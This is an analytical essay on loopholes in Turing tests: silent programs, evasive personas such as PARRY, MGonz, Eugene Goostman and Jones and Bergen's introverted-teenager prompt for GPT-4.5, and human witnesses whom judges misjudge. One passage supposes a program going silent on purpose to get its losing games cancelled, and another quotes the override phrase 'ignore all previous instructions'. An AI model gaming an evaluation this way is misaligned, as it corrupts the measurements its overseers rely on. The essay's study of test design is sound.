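Their best example is the judge who questioned Cleverbot. This judge had a fluent conversation with the human witness, correctly marked that witness "human", and knew that the other witness had to be a machine, but still insisted on marking Cleverbot "unsure".

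This is the only one of the four cases that is relevant to the question, because Warwick and Shah do not report how Brother Jerome's judges marked the people they were talking to at the same time. A judge who was unsure about both witnesses had no basis for a deduction. The score sheet may also have encouraged the mistake, since judges marked each witness separately and could give inconsistent answers. Cleverbot's judge may have used "unsure" to mean that the witness had given her nothing to assess, which was true. If she had only had to say which witness was the human, she would have answered correctly without deducing anything.

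Elimination can also help the machine. Judges quite often take real people for machines, and Warwick and Shah note that a judge who does so may conclude that the silent witness is the human. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, judges called real people human in only 67 per cent of games. Suppose judges in a three-party test were just as suspicious of the witness who talks, and identified the silent one purely by elimination. A silent program would then win 33 per cent of its games, enough for the 30 per cent mark. But these judges would have to ignore the silence itself. A judge who compares the two witnesses will rarely decide that the one who said nothing is more likely to be a person than the one who talked for five minutes, however awkwardly.

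### Cancelling silent conversations

Warwick and Shah consider fixing this problem by having the organisers void any conversation in which a witness is silent for longer than 15 or 20 seconds. They reject the idea for several reasons.

The rule would have to apply to people as well as machines, so the organisers might have to tell the human witnesses to answer promptly. Warwick and Shah fear that this would make people behave mechanically and so be easier to imitate. Their software sent a message only when the witness pressed the return key, so without a timer on the keys, the rule could cut off someone who was still typing a long sentence. They add that Turing set no time limit for replies.

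These are good objections to a limit of 20 seconds. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue takes about 30 seconds over a sum, so the rule would have cancelled Turing's own example. In Warwick and Shah's invented conversation about age, the witness needs 16 seconds to return a greeting and 25 to refuse to give its age. A limit of two minutes would avoid most of these problems. An instruction to answer does not turn a person into a machine, either. In Turing's original game the woman's task was to help the judge, which she could not have done by staying silent.

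Warwick and Shah also call it unscientific to ignore results because we "do not like the look of them". They would be right if the organisers chose which results to discard after reading the verdicts. But experimenters routinely set rules for excluding data before they begin, and a faulty connection is one of the best reasons to exclude a result. It is odd that Warwick and Shah insist on keeping these results when they attribute them to broken equipment.

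Excluding witnesses can have side effects, though, as it did in the 1991 contest. The organisers had planned for four human witnesses and six programs, but because of the faulty computers they started with only two of the people. They had already told the judges that at least two witnesses were human. With exactly two left, a judge who followed the instructions and mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Shieber thinks this may account for one or two of the errors in the programs' favour.

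They also object that a programmer could easily get round the rule. The program could type a few letters and delete them, or send a full stop, as Brother Jerome did. The same objection applies to any rule that measures only activity, including the minimum number of messages that some recent experimenters require.

A worse problem, which Warwick and Shah do not raise, is that a program could go silent on purpose to get the games it was losing cancelled. Suppose it plays ten games and would fool the judge in three. In five of the other seven, it detects that it is losing and stops replying, and the organisers cancel those games. Its score rises from three out of ten (30 per cent) to three out of five (60 per cent). Organisers can avoid this by checking the equipment whenever a witness goes silent. If the connection or the program has failed, they can run the game again. If both are working,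 the silence is the program's own behaviour and the verdict should stand.

As a last resort, Warwick and Shah suggest recording every silent conversation as "unsure", but they would rather let the judge decide. Under their scoring, an automatic "unsure" would also give the machine a point each time.

### Weizenbaum's typewriter

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, made much the same point about silence as Warwick and Shah in a July 1974 letter to the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. Warwick and Shah nevertheless describe silence as a major loophole that nobody had pointed out before.

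Weizenbaum was making fun of PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had built at Stanford to simulate a patient with paranoia. Colby and his colleagues had shown psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. Shieber quotes Weizenbaum's response, which announced a model of infantile autism. Weizenbaum said that it responded exactly as an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all", and that it could run on a plain typewriter with no computer attached. The joke relies on a crude and false picture of autism, but it shows that if a simulation only has to match the patients' replies, and the patients do not reply, a typewriter is a perfect simulation.

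The typewriter without a computer closely resembles Warwick and Shah's suggestion, published about 42 years later, that the computer could be removed. They cite neither Weizenbaum nor Shieber, who had repeated the joke in an article about practical Turing tests. Their own contribution was to find real conversations in which a machine had fallen silent and work out how a particular scoring rule would count them.

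The two arguments also differ in why silence succeeds. Weizenbaum compared his typewriter with patients who, in the joke, never answer. This is the case in which 100 per cent of people are silent and even the best judge can only guess. Warwick and Shah's machines were compared with volunteers who had come to talk, so the machines' silence ought to have stood out. It earned points only because of how the organisers counted "unsure". A forced choice would remove those points, but it would not solve the problem of the typewriter, because a judge could not tell it from the patients.

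In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1975), a reply to his critics, Colby conceded that asking which is the person and which the machine is not a stringent test, since "almost anything is accepted as being human". He preferred to have people rate the interviews on scales from 0 to 9. For understanding of language, a newer version of PARRY averaged 5.48 and the real patients 7.42, so the ratings showed a difference even though the psychiatrists had been unable to tell the two apart. These patients answered questions, so a silent typewriter posing as one of them would presumably have scored close to 0. If the patients had been as silent as the ones in Weizenbaum's joke, the raters would have had nothing to score for either the typewriter or the patients.

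## Personas that excuse short or evasive answers

Weizenbaum's typewriter could stand in for a patient because of how people expected the patient to behave. Expectations can also help programs that do write. A judge who thinks she is talking to someone suspicious, rude or very young will excuse answers that would otherwise reveal a machine.

Suppose a program misunderstands 60 per cent of questions and gives irrelevant answers to them. If ordinary people do this with 5 per cent of questions, an irrelevant answer is 12 times as probable from the program as from a person, and two or three such answers are nearly enough to identify the program. Now suppose that all the human witnesses are psychiatric patients who give irrelevant answers 40 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5. The program understands no more than before, but an irrelevant answer is now only weak evidence that the witness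 is a program.

A perfect judge would also consider how many of the human witnesses resemble the machine's persona. If the machine always plays a sullen teenager and very few of the human witnesses are sullen teenagers, sullenness is strong evidence that a witness is the machine, just as silence is when most people talk. But real judges seldom know which persona the machine uses, and they usually meet it only once or twice, so the persona can fool them even if hardly any of the human witnesses resemble it.

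### A patient who distrusts the doctor

In the tests of PARRY, Colby's simulated patient, every human witness fitted the persona because they were all hospital patients diagnosed with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program searched each message for words and phrases that it could classify as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a number for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and a third number, for mistrust, rose with both. PARRY then used the topic and the three numbers to pick a reply from lists that its programmers had written.

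If PARRY recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one. These replies look like suspicion when they come from a paranoid patient, though from most people they would look like a failure to follow the conversation.

Psychiatrists took some of PARRY's poor replies as signs of a defensive patient. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes an earlier experiment in which eight psychiatrists interviewed patients by teletype and commented as they went along. Nobody had told them that one of the patients might be a program. One psychiatrist followed up a remark about the underworld by asking "How do you mean?", and PARRY gave the nonsensical reply "Shouldn't I be?" He concluded that his question hadn't worked very well. When PARRY next answered a question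 with a question, he called it "a kind of evasiveness about my evasiveness" and said that this was common with paranoia. Later he noticed that another reply did not follow from his question, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. A second psychiatrist found one reply so uninformative that it was hard to rate, but thought it might be "guarded".

The persona didn't always protect the program as its makers intended. Dozens of clinicians tried versions of PARRY informally, and three diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues traced this to the program's poor grasp of language, which made it seem inattentive. These three clinicians still attributed the program's mistakes to a human condition.

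In a 1972 identification test, Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a real patient, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. They then sent the same pairs to 100 members of a society of computer scientists, who might be expected to recognize a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

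With only 41 replies, the true figure for psychiatrists could plausibly lie between about 36 and 66 per cent, so they may have had a modest ability to spot the program. A bigger weakness is that these judges could not ask questions. Colby and Hilf had hidden the program's involvement from the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews so that they would not ask "irrelevant questions", meaning questions designed to expose a machine. The transcripts therefore contained very little that could have exposed the program. Colby and Hilf admit that it would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

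Colby and colleagues noticed the same effect with people who weren't patients. In informal trials, ordinary judges could not tell a human witness from a program with a limited understanding of language if the human joked or played games instead of answering candidly. Judges recognize such programs because the programs break the normal rules of conversation, and this method fails when the people break those rules too.

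### Insults from a program without a memory

Unlike PARRY, which kept track of its mood and the topic, MGonz kept track of nothing. Mark Humphrys wrote it as a student at University College Dublin. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes it as a version of ELIZA with added profanity and aggression. It looked for certain words in the latest message and sent a stock reply. For example, it answered "i dont believe it" if the message began with "yes", and denied that anything was ok if the message began with "ok".

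In February 1989, Humphrys connected MGonz to BITNET, a computer network that linked universities, where it answered messages sent to him while he was away. On 2 May, a stranger at Drake University in Iowa wrote to him and ended up arguing with the program for an hour and a half. It asked the stranger several times when he had last had sex, and after it disputed his first answer, he admitted he had exaggerated.

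An abusive persona suits a program like this because people who are trading insults don't expect each other to listen. A polite stranger who ignored every answer and repeated his questions would seem very odd, but someone who did the same while insulting you would just seem unpleasant. The man at Drake noticed the repetition and complained that MGonz sounded like "a goddamn robot that repeats everything", but he explained this by saying that Humphrys had assigned his favourite insults to special keys.

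Humphrys credits surprise as much as the abuse. The man had no reason to think a program might answer his message. Friends who knew about MGonz soon got bored with it. When an earlier version went back online in 1998, openly identified as a chatbot, one user told it three times that it was responding to stimuli.

Humphrys concludes that trickery can pass the Turing test, and that passing it therefore does not show intelligence. One conversation is weak evidence for that. Nobody asked the man at Drake for a verdict, he had no human witness to compare MGonz with, and he did not know he might be talking to a program. The conversation does show how little a program needs to keep a quarrel going. A judge who knew that one of the witnesses was a machine would presumably have taken the repetition more seriously.

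The judges who met the chatbot Eugene Goostman in 2014 knew that they were looking for machines. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so that his age could explain why he knew so little and his nationality could explain his flawed English. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, describes its replies as largely canned, and deliberately puerile and evasive. When he asked whether it read *The New Yorker*, it replied that it read so many books that it couldn't remember which ones. A 2012 account of the program, which Marcus quotes, says that it changed the subject, asked its own questions and made jokes when it had no good answer.

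These ploys got Goostman past the organisers' 30 per cent mark. Marcus thinks a judge who understood how such programs work would soon see through the illusion, because the constant deflection becomes obvious. If he is right, Goostman succeeded largely because the judges misread his evasions, putting them down to his age.

### The introverted 19-year-old

PARRY, MGonz and Goostman needed their personas because they could not hold a normal conversation. Large language models can hold one, but they also did much better in the Turing test when researchers gave them a persona. The main evidence is the three-party experiment that Jones and Bergen released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *PNAS* in May 2026.

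They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, whose average age was 21, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, whose average age was 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. In her four rounds as judge, a participant met one machine from each of four groups:

- ELIZA or GPT-4o, as a baseline
- GPT-4.5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona
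- LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona
- GPT-4.5 with the persona

The judge wrote first in both conversations, and the two sides then took turns. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and the machines' replies arrived after a short delay that depended on the length of the reply. Judges could stop early once they had decided. They were not told their results between rounds, so a judge who had mistaken the persona for a human did not know of her mistake when she next encountered it. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games after exclusions, some of which were for having too few messages. The median game length was eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

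Every language model was told that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The shared instructions also included the rules, a description of the screen, some recent news and facts that real participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses currently on offer. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. He does not try hard and usually answers in fewer than five words, but he still engages with what the judge writes.

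In a conversation of eight messages, the witness writes about four. A model that followed the prompt would therefore have written perhaps 20 words before the judge decided. It would have responded to the judge but given her very little to assess. It would still have done much more than the silent programs, because answering an unexpected question appropriately in four words takes some understanding of the question. A program that relied on a list of canned lines would soon give answers that didn't fit.

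Jones and Bergen chose this character after an exploratory study, in which they tried five prompts with seven models and kept the prompt and the two models that did best.

| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 |
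| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate dropped from 73 to 36 per cent and LLaMa's from 56 to 38 per cent. GPT-4o won 21 per cent of its games, slightly less than ELIZA's 23 per cent.

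Both models passed with the persona, meaning that judges did not identify the human significantly more often than chance. Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the actual person. Without the persona, students chose each model significantly less than 50 per cent of the time, but Prolific participants did not, so on a more lenient reading the models still passed with one of the two groups.

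Both models won more often among the Prolific participants than among the students, even though their 19-year-old character was about 20 years younger than the average Prolific participant. The persona evidently did not need to resemble the real witnesses to beat them. This doesn't show that the mismatch helped, because every machine in the table, including ELIZA, did better with the Prolific group. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on things they had in common, such as current slang and places to have lunch on campus.

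### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is little time to learn anything about a person who answers in four words. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the experiment again with 205 new participants from Prolific, who played for fifteen minutes and could not stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The median conversation now had 22 messages.

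GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59 per cent), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56 per cent) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17 per cent). Both language models passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant, and LLaMa's was not significant.

These results make it hard to attribute the first ones to time pressure alone. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the time limit both changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. LLaMa was tested with the persona in both experiments, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but a gap of this size could also be chance.

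In the longer experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer. If the model kept to fewer than five words per reply, its roughly 11 replies in a typical conversation would have totaled about 50 words in 15 minutes.

### What the judges asked and how they decided

Jones and Bergen classified the judges' questions in the five-minute games, and a game could fall into more than one category. Judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the look of the screen, in 13 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

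The questions were very easy for this persona to handle, because nobody expects a shy teenager to say much about his day, and four words are a good answer to "how are you?". A reasoning problem would be harder to evade, because even a bored teenager either gets it right or doesn't, and the way he goes wrong may help the judge tell whether he is human.

The most accurate judges were the few who wrote something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its orders. Jones and Bergen caution that the tactics may not explain the accuracy, since skilful judges may simply have been the ones to think of them. Questions about the weather were among the least effective, as were questions about human experiences such as being in love, which models have read a great deal about.

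When the judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of writing (27 per cent), such as a typing error, followed by the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. Many could only say that they had a feeling.

Some judges did hold evasion against a witness. One complained that a witness "kept avoiding questions", and another that a witness always asked a question back. Verdicts based on how directly a witness handled questions were among the most accurate. So were those in which the judge took ignorance as a sign of a person because any AI would have known the answer. The instruction to stay engaged therefore probably helped the models, since a character who briefly admits to not knowing much benefits from that belief about AI, but one who dodges every question arouses suspicion.

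### Equal scores for unequal programs

ELIZA does little more than turn the judge's words into questions, while GPT-4o can write an essay, solve equations and explain a joke. If the win rate measured ability, GPT-4o should have finished far ahead of ELIZA, but their win rates were within two percentage points of each other. Knowing that one of them had won in this test would therefore have given an evaluator almost no help in telling which of the two it was.

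ELIZA and GPT-4o seem to have reached the same score for opposite reasons. Jones and Bergen found that many of the judges who took ELIZA for a human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to behave. One thought it was being sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." ELIZA is not capable of sarcasm, so the judges had supplied the persona themselves, and it excused ELIZA's failures much as rudeness had excused those of MGonz. GPT-4o was presumably identified as an AI because it wrote like the helpful assistants the judges already knew.

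GPT-4o scored much higher in an earlier two-party experiment, which Jones and Bergen cite. When it had a persona, judges took it for a human 77 per cent of the time. The two formats are not directly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that its instructions contributed to its low score in the three-party test.

Adding a persona to the prompt was alone enough to double GPT-4.5's win rate, raising it by 37 percentage points. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o when neither had a persona was smaller, at 15 points.

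The model still made a difference. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had identical persona prompts, yet GPT-4.5 won 17 percentage points more often, a gap too large to put down to luck. So one model could outdo another even when both played a character who says very little. The win rates don't show whether GPT-4.5 won because it understood the judges better or because it was better at sounding like a teenager.

Jones and Bergen explain the persona's success by arguing that the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it matches her idea of an AI. This also explains how a machine can seem more human than a person. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes that people make, not by showing off their knowledge.

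### Could tricks alone have won?

Marcus saw nothing new in the result. He thinks the Turing test measures human gullibility and that the models, like Goostman before them, relied on tricks. He points out that GPT-4.5 had to be coached to play a young, slangy introvert, and that fooling people for a few minutes is very different from fooling a trained judge for hours. He also credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly noticing that the paper's details made it less convincing than the excitement about it suggested.

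Marcus goes too far when he writes that without the persona, ChatGPT "gets beaten by ELIZA". That is true only of GPT-4o, which lost by less than two percentage points. GPT-4.5 without the persona had a win rate 12 percentage points higher than ELIZA's, although the difference was not statistically significant in either group of participants alone. The fifteen-minute games, which came after his essay, also weaken the complaint about time, but they were much shorter than the hours he had in mind, and the judges had no training. Jones and Bergen themselves propose longer tests, expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback.

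Jones and Bergen reply to the objection about coaching that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no instructions would fail trivially, because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and they do not think this would change the conclusion.

This is a fair answer to the charge that prompting is cheating, but it leaves open who should get the credit for the strategy. Although the models without a persona were told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, they did not arrive at terse, slightly ignorant answers on their own. The researchers came up with that approach, with the help of an exploratory study. Bergen concedes this when he says that the models can appear human-like but may lack the ability "to figure out what it would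 take to appear human-like".

Jones and Bergen also argue that a machine could not pass the three-party test by superficial tricks alone, though it could fail for superficial reasons. The judge talks to a real person as well as the machine, so to reach 50 per cent the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. They accept, however, that the judges' interest in style gives some support to the idea that the models passed by such tricks.

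The comparison with a real person does rule out some tricks. A program that merely seems plausible, as Goostman did, will lose to a person who seems more plausible. But a program can still win without displaying any deeper ability. If a judge asks both witnesses about their weekend, both will probably give acceptable answers, and she has to choose on some other basis. If she chooses the one with more slang and fewer capital letters, a superficial trick has decided the game. Small talk came up in 61 per cent of games, so this may have happened often. The argument does establish that the models could keep up with people on whatever the judges happened to ask.

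GPT-4.5's 73 per cent also shows that the judges could in principle have told it from the people. If its conversations had been indistinguishable from the people's, the judges would have been right about half the time. They were right in 27 per cent of games, and would have been right in 73 per cent if each had reversed her verdict. This is an extreme readout failure, because the witnesses differed and the judges took the difference as evidence for the wrong answer. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that one could see such a result as failing a test of indistinguishability, but respond that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a machine may outdo most people at this just as it may at writing poetry.

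We cannot tell from ELIZA's poor score whether tricks were enough. ELIZA served as a floor control, a program known to be incapable whose win rate provides a baseline. But it writes like a psychotherapist, asking question after question, rather than like the introverted 19-year-old, so its 23 per cent win rate does not show how well an incapable program could do with the teenage persona. A better control would be a simple program with a few hundred short, slangy replies, or a small language model with the same persona prompt. If either had won half of its games, the case that tricks were enough would be very strong. If both had won about 20 per cent, Jones and Bergen's reply would be much more convincing.

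### Brevity, slang and low effort

The persona prompt changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them raised the win rate. This matters because the changes would help a machine in different ways.

Short answers give even a perfect judge less evidence, because a witness who writes 20 words has fewer chances to make a revealing mistake than one who writes 200. If this accounts for most of the 37 points, the result is close to an encoding failure, and one remedy is to make witnesses write more.

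Slang also misleads judges who think of AI as formal and correct, because they will take "nah" and a missing apostrophe as signs of a person. Longer answers wouldn't help them much, since the model can keep up the slang however long the answers are, but judges might learn to stop trusting slang as evidence.

Once a judge decides that a witness isn't trying, she no longer expects answers to hard questions, so she learns nothing when the witness fails to give them. PARRY's paranoia excused its evasive answers in the same way. To remove this excuse, the organisers would have to make sure that the human witnesses were trying, and tell the judges so.

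The character's age and shyness may also have mattered. Researchers could separate the effects of the persona's three main features by writing eight prompts, one for each combination of short or long answers, slang or standard English, and low or high effort. With about a thousand games, roughly the size of Jones and Bergen's experiment, they could compare 500 games that had a given feature with 500 that did not. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Jones and Bergen call for research on which features of a prompt make a model seem human, but their own experiment compared only the full persona with none.

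Jones and Bergen did not give the persona to any of the human witnesses, who had to convince the judge as themselves, while the best models used a persona that had already proved successful. They note that people might have done as well as the model if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A game with two human witnesses, only one of whom plays the persona, would show how much the persona helps.

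## Human witnesses who hold back and judges who do not probe

Jones and Bergen's human witnesses only had to convince the judge that they were human, but in the two-party test of 2024, judges mistook a third of them for machines. Researchers call this the confederate effect ("confederate" is the Loebner Prize committee's word for a human witness). Kevin Warwick told Live Science that people are very often mistaken for machines.

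In a three-party test, every such error is a win for the machine, so its score depends partly on how hard the human witnesses try. Suppose a program wins 10 per cent of its games against witnesses who answer fully and 50 per cent against those who hold back. If 30 per cent of the witnesses hold back, its overall score rises from 10 to 22 per cent.

Judges can also mistake a human witness for a machine because she knows too much, as happened to a woman at the first Loebner contest.

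### The Shakespeare expert and the whimsical program

Equipment failures that afternoon in 1991 left two human witnesses to compete with six programs. The committee had chosen ten judges with no special knowledge of computers from members of the public who answered a newspaper advertisement. Each judge talked to every witness for about seven minutes, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked where in the ranking they thought the machines ended and the people began.

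The committee knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so it added two rules. Judges had to keep to a single topic for each witness, and they had to respond naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The programs' topics included burgundy wines, dry martinis and troubles in relationships. One of the two human witnesses discussed women's clothing, and the other, Cynthia Clay, discussed Shakespeare.

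The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic. Shieber objects that whimsy is a style rather than a topic, and that here it meant a string of non sequiturs. When a judge said that he was ready for some fun and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, the program replied that nobody does much about the weather, then asked why he needed to tell it that he was ready for fun. This reply would look like a fault in a conversation about wine, but a judge who expects whimsy may take it for the joke. Shieber calls the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program whose paranoia excused the same sort of reply. He thinks Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

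Five of the ten judges classed Weintraub's program as human, enough for it to pass by either of the usual thresholds. The other five programs together fooled judges only three times in 50 conversations.

The rule against trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that limits on the judges' questions lead people to overestimate programs.

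Clay had no such protection. By Shieber's count, three judges took her for a machine, although Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted only two such errors. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Yet Clay was clearly engaged. When a judge asked her why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she answered "His brooding" and steered the conversation back to Shakespeare. The answer required some knowledge of both the play and Cuomo, and it was much better evidence of a person than anything the whimsical program wrote.

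The question about Cuomo alarmed the referees, who could not tell whether it was still about Shakespeare. They had the same trouble when they tried to settle the rules in advance. They thought a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but were unsure whether she could ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo. Shieber argues that the restrictions defeated the purpose of the test, since Turing chose conversation because it can turn to any subject. He adds that narrowing the topic does not make a program's task simpler, just as Charles Babbage's calculating machine would have been no more successful if he had limited it to multiplying even numbers.

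He also thought the contest rewarded the wrong work. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. A man with springs on his shoes won the first year, and everyone else spent the next year building bigger springs. Weintraub's program won again in 1992, with "men vs. women" as its official topic. By 1995 the organisers had dropped the restrictions, and judges could ask trick questions or type gibberish.

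Shieber concluded that any behavioural test was either too hard for the programs of the day or too easy to win by tricks. The first objection no longer holds, because language models can talk about any topic a judge raises. But a test is still too easy to win by tricks when the judges ask only for things that a trick can supply.

### Four people who failed to seem human

The human witnesses in Warwick and Shah's contests had less reason to try than Clay did. The organisers told them to be themselves and not to reveal who they were, and offered them no reward for seeming human.

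Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, print 13 conversations from contests at Bletchley Park in 2012 and the Royal Society in 2014. In these conversations, judges mistook four of the seven human witnesses for machines. Their earlier paper, *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015), examines errors of this kind at Bletchley Park and looks for the habits of questioning that cause them.

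One of the four said "I do not have a name" and didn't recall going to school or working. The witness also said they had no plans for the weekend and had never been to Bletchley Park, where the contest was taking place. Warwick and Shah suggest that the witness misunderstood the question about Bletchley Park, and they call the judge's verdict defensible. The organisers may share the blame, because someone who took the instruction about personal information literally might well refuse to admit to a name or a job.

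Another judge opened with the word "pastasciutta", an Italian word for pasta, and asked whether anything about it was familiar. The human witness replied that they could see nothing sexual in it, which puzzled the judge, and then said "I am bored with it". The judge asked for a little effort and, after some talk about time zones, decided that the witness was definitely a machine. Warwick and Shah blame gaps in knowledge, because the judge apparently didn't know that "familiar" has an old sexual sense. But the witness had also stopped trying, and the judge had chosen a poor test, since plenty of people and programs would fail to recognise "pastasciutta".

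The other two, one of them Warwick himself, were talkative. When a judge said "I'm good", Warwick asked whether that was a name, as in *The Good Life*, a British television comedy about a couple, Tom and Barbara Good. The judge had evidently never heard of it and marked him as definitely a machine. None of the six judges who questioned Warwick that day classified him as human.

The fourth was a man who wanted to talk about bands, and his judge was a teenage girl. She typed "i see dead people", a line from the film *The Sixth Sense*, and he replied that *Dead Cities* was a good album. Warwick and Shah attribute her mistake to a generation gap. His reply also looks like that of a program searching its memory for a match to the word "dead".

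A witness can say very little and still convince the judge. One man answered "nopes" twice, did not know what a limerick was and did not care much for films. The judge had begun by mentioning that the World Cup was on that week (it was actually the European Championship), and about four minutes later asked the man to recall the event. He answered "football world cup", and the judge correctly marked him as human. A program that responds only to the latest message could not have given that three-word answer.

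### The "Most Human Human"

The writer Brian Christian tried to avoid these mistakes when he was a human witness at the 2009 Loebner Prize. In Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*, he recalls that he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. None of the judges took him for a computer, and he won the title of "Most Human Human", which goes to the person judges most easily identify as human.

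Personal details were a good way for Christian to distinguish himself from the chatbots he was up against. The chatbots assembled their replies from fragments of stored conversations, so each reply could make sense even when the conversation as a whole did not. One told him that it was happily married and also that it was still looking for love. A person who mentions her sister can say more about the sister three questions later, and a judge who follows up will find that the story is consistent.

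Judges notice this kind of commitment. In *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test*, the journalist Dan Falk describes a conversation at Bletchley Park in 2012 with a witness who liked *Star Wars*. Falk asked whether they could agree that the prequels were bad. The witness replied that George Lucas should be shot, and Falk decided that only a real film fan could be so angry. The witness had responded to his question, taken a side and named someone he hadn't mentioned.

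Christian's success is one man's result in one contest, and he is a professional writer who had prepared for it. Warwick was lively too, but he failed to convince any of his six judges, perhaps because his joke worked only if the judge knew the programme, while anyone can follow a story about someone's own life. Christian's strategy also might not distinguish a person from a machine today, because a language model can invent a sister and describe her consistently for five minutes.

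### How often is low effort to blame?

Of the five misidentified people described above, two held back and three knew things that their judges did not expect or recognise. That proportion means little, because Warwick and Shah chose which conversations to print. Their figures for Eugene Goostman give a rough idea of how common the errors were at the Royal Society. Judges failed to identify Goostman correctly in 33 per cent of its tests. Adding the tests in which they failed to recognise the human raises the figure to 45 per cent, so in about one test in eight the judge recognised Goostman as a machine but did not recognise the other witness as a person. The figures don't show how many of those witnesses were bored and how many were well informed.

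To test whether low effort leads judges to mistake human witnesses for machines, researchers could have raters who do not know the verdicts score each human witness for effort, then compare the error rates for low and high scorers. Low effort would explain much of the overall error rate only if it were common and made mistakes much more likely. Suppose a fifth of the human witnesses make little effort and judges take 40 per cent of them for machines, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is then 32 per cent, and it would fall only to 30 per cent if everybody tried hard.

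The effect of holding back may also have changed since 2012. A witness with no name and no plans resembled the chatbots of that time, which were bad at conversation. The judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party test expected an AI to be fluent and well informed, and the short, lazy answers of the 19-year-old persona helped the machines win. Judges may therefore be less likely than before to mistake people who hold back for machines, and more likely to mistake people like Clay for them. This is a guess, since only machines played the persona.

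A bored human witness weakens the test even if the judge correctly calls him human, because his answers make similar answers from a machine less suspicious.

### Judges who cannot ask

Judges can also fail to probe, sometimes because of how the organisers set up the test. The 1991 judges were not allowed to ask revealing questions, and the psychiatrists who compared PARRY's transcripts with those of real patients had no chance to ask any.

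Researchers now call a test displaced when people who took no part in the conversation read the transcript and decide whether the witness was human. In an inverted test, a machine does the judging. Hager and colleagues trace the inverted test to Stuart Watt, who proposed it in 1996 to find out whether a machine recognises minds the way people do.

Researchers tried both versions in 2024, using transcripts from an interactive Turing test. Human readers and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations. The readers saw every word that the judges had seen, but they could not choose the questions. A judge knows what she expected to hear and can ask about an answer that seems odd, while a reader has to hope that the judge asked.

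### Judges who do not ask well

Most judges are free to ask whatever they like but make little use of that freedom. In one conversation from the Royal Society, a judge asked Goostman for its height, weight, gender, age and qualifications, and asked what it was aware of. Goostman gave its height, age and gender and dodged the rest. None of the six questions followed up on anything Goostman had written. The judge ended up equally unsure about Goostman and the human witness.

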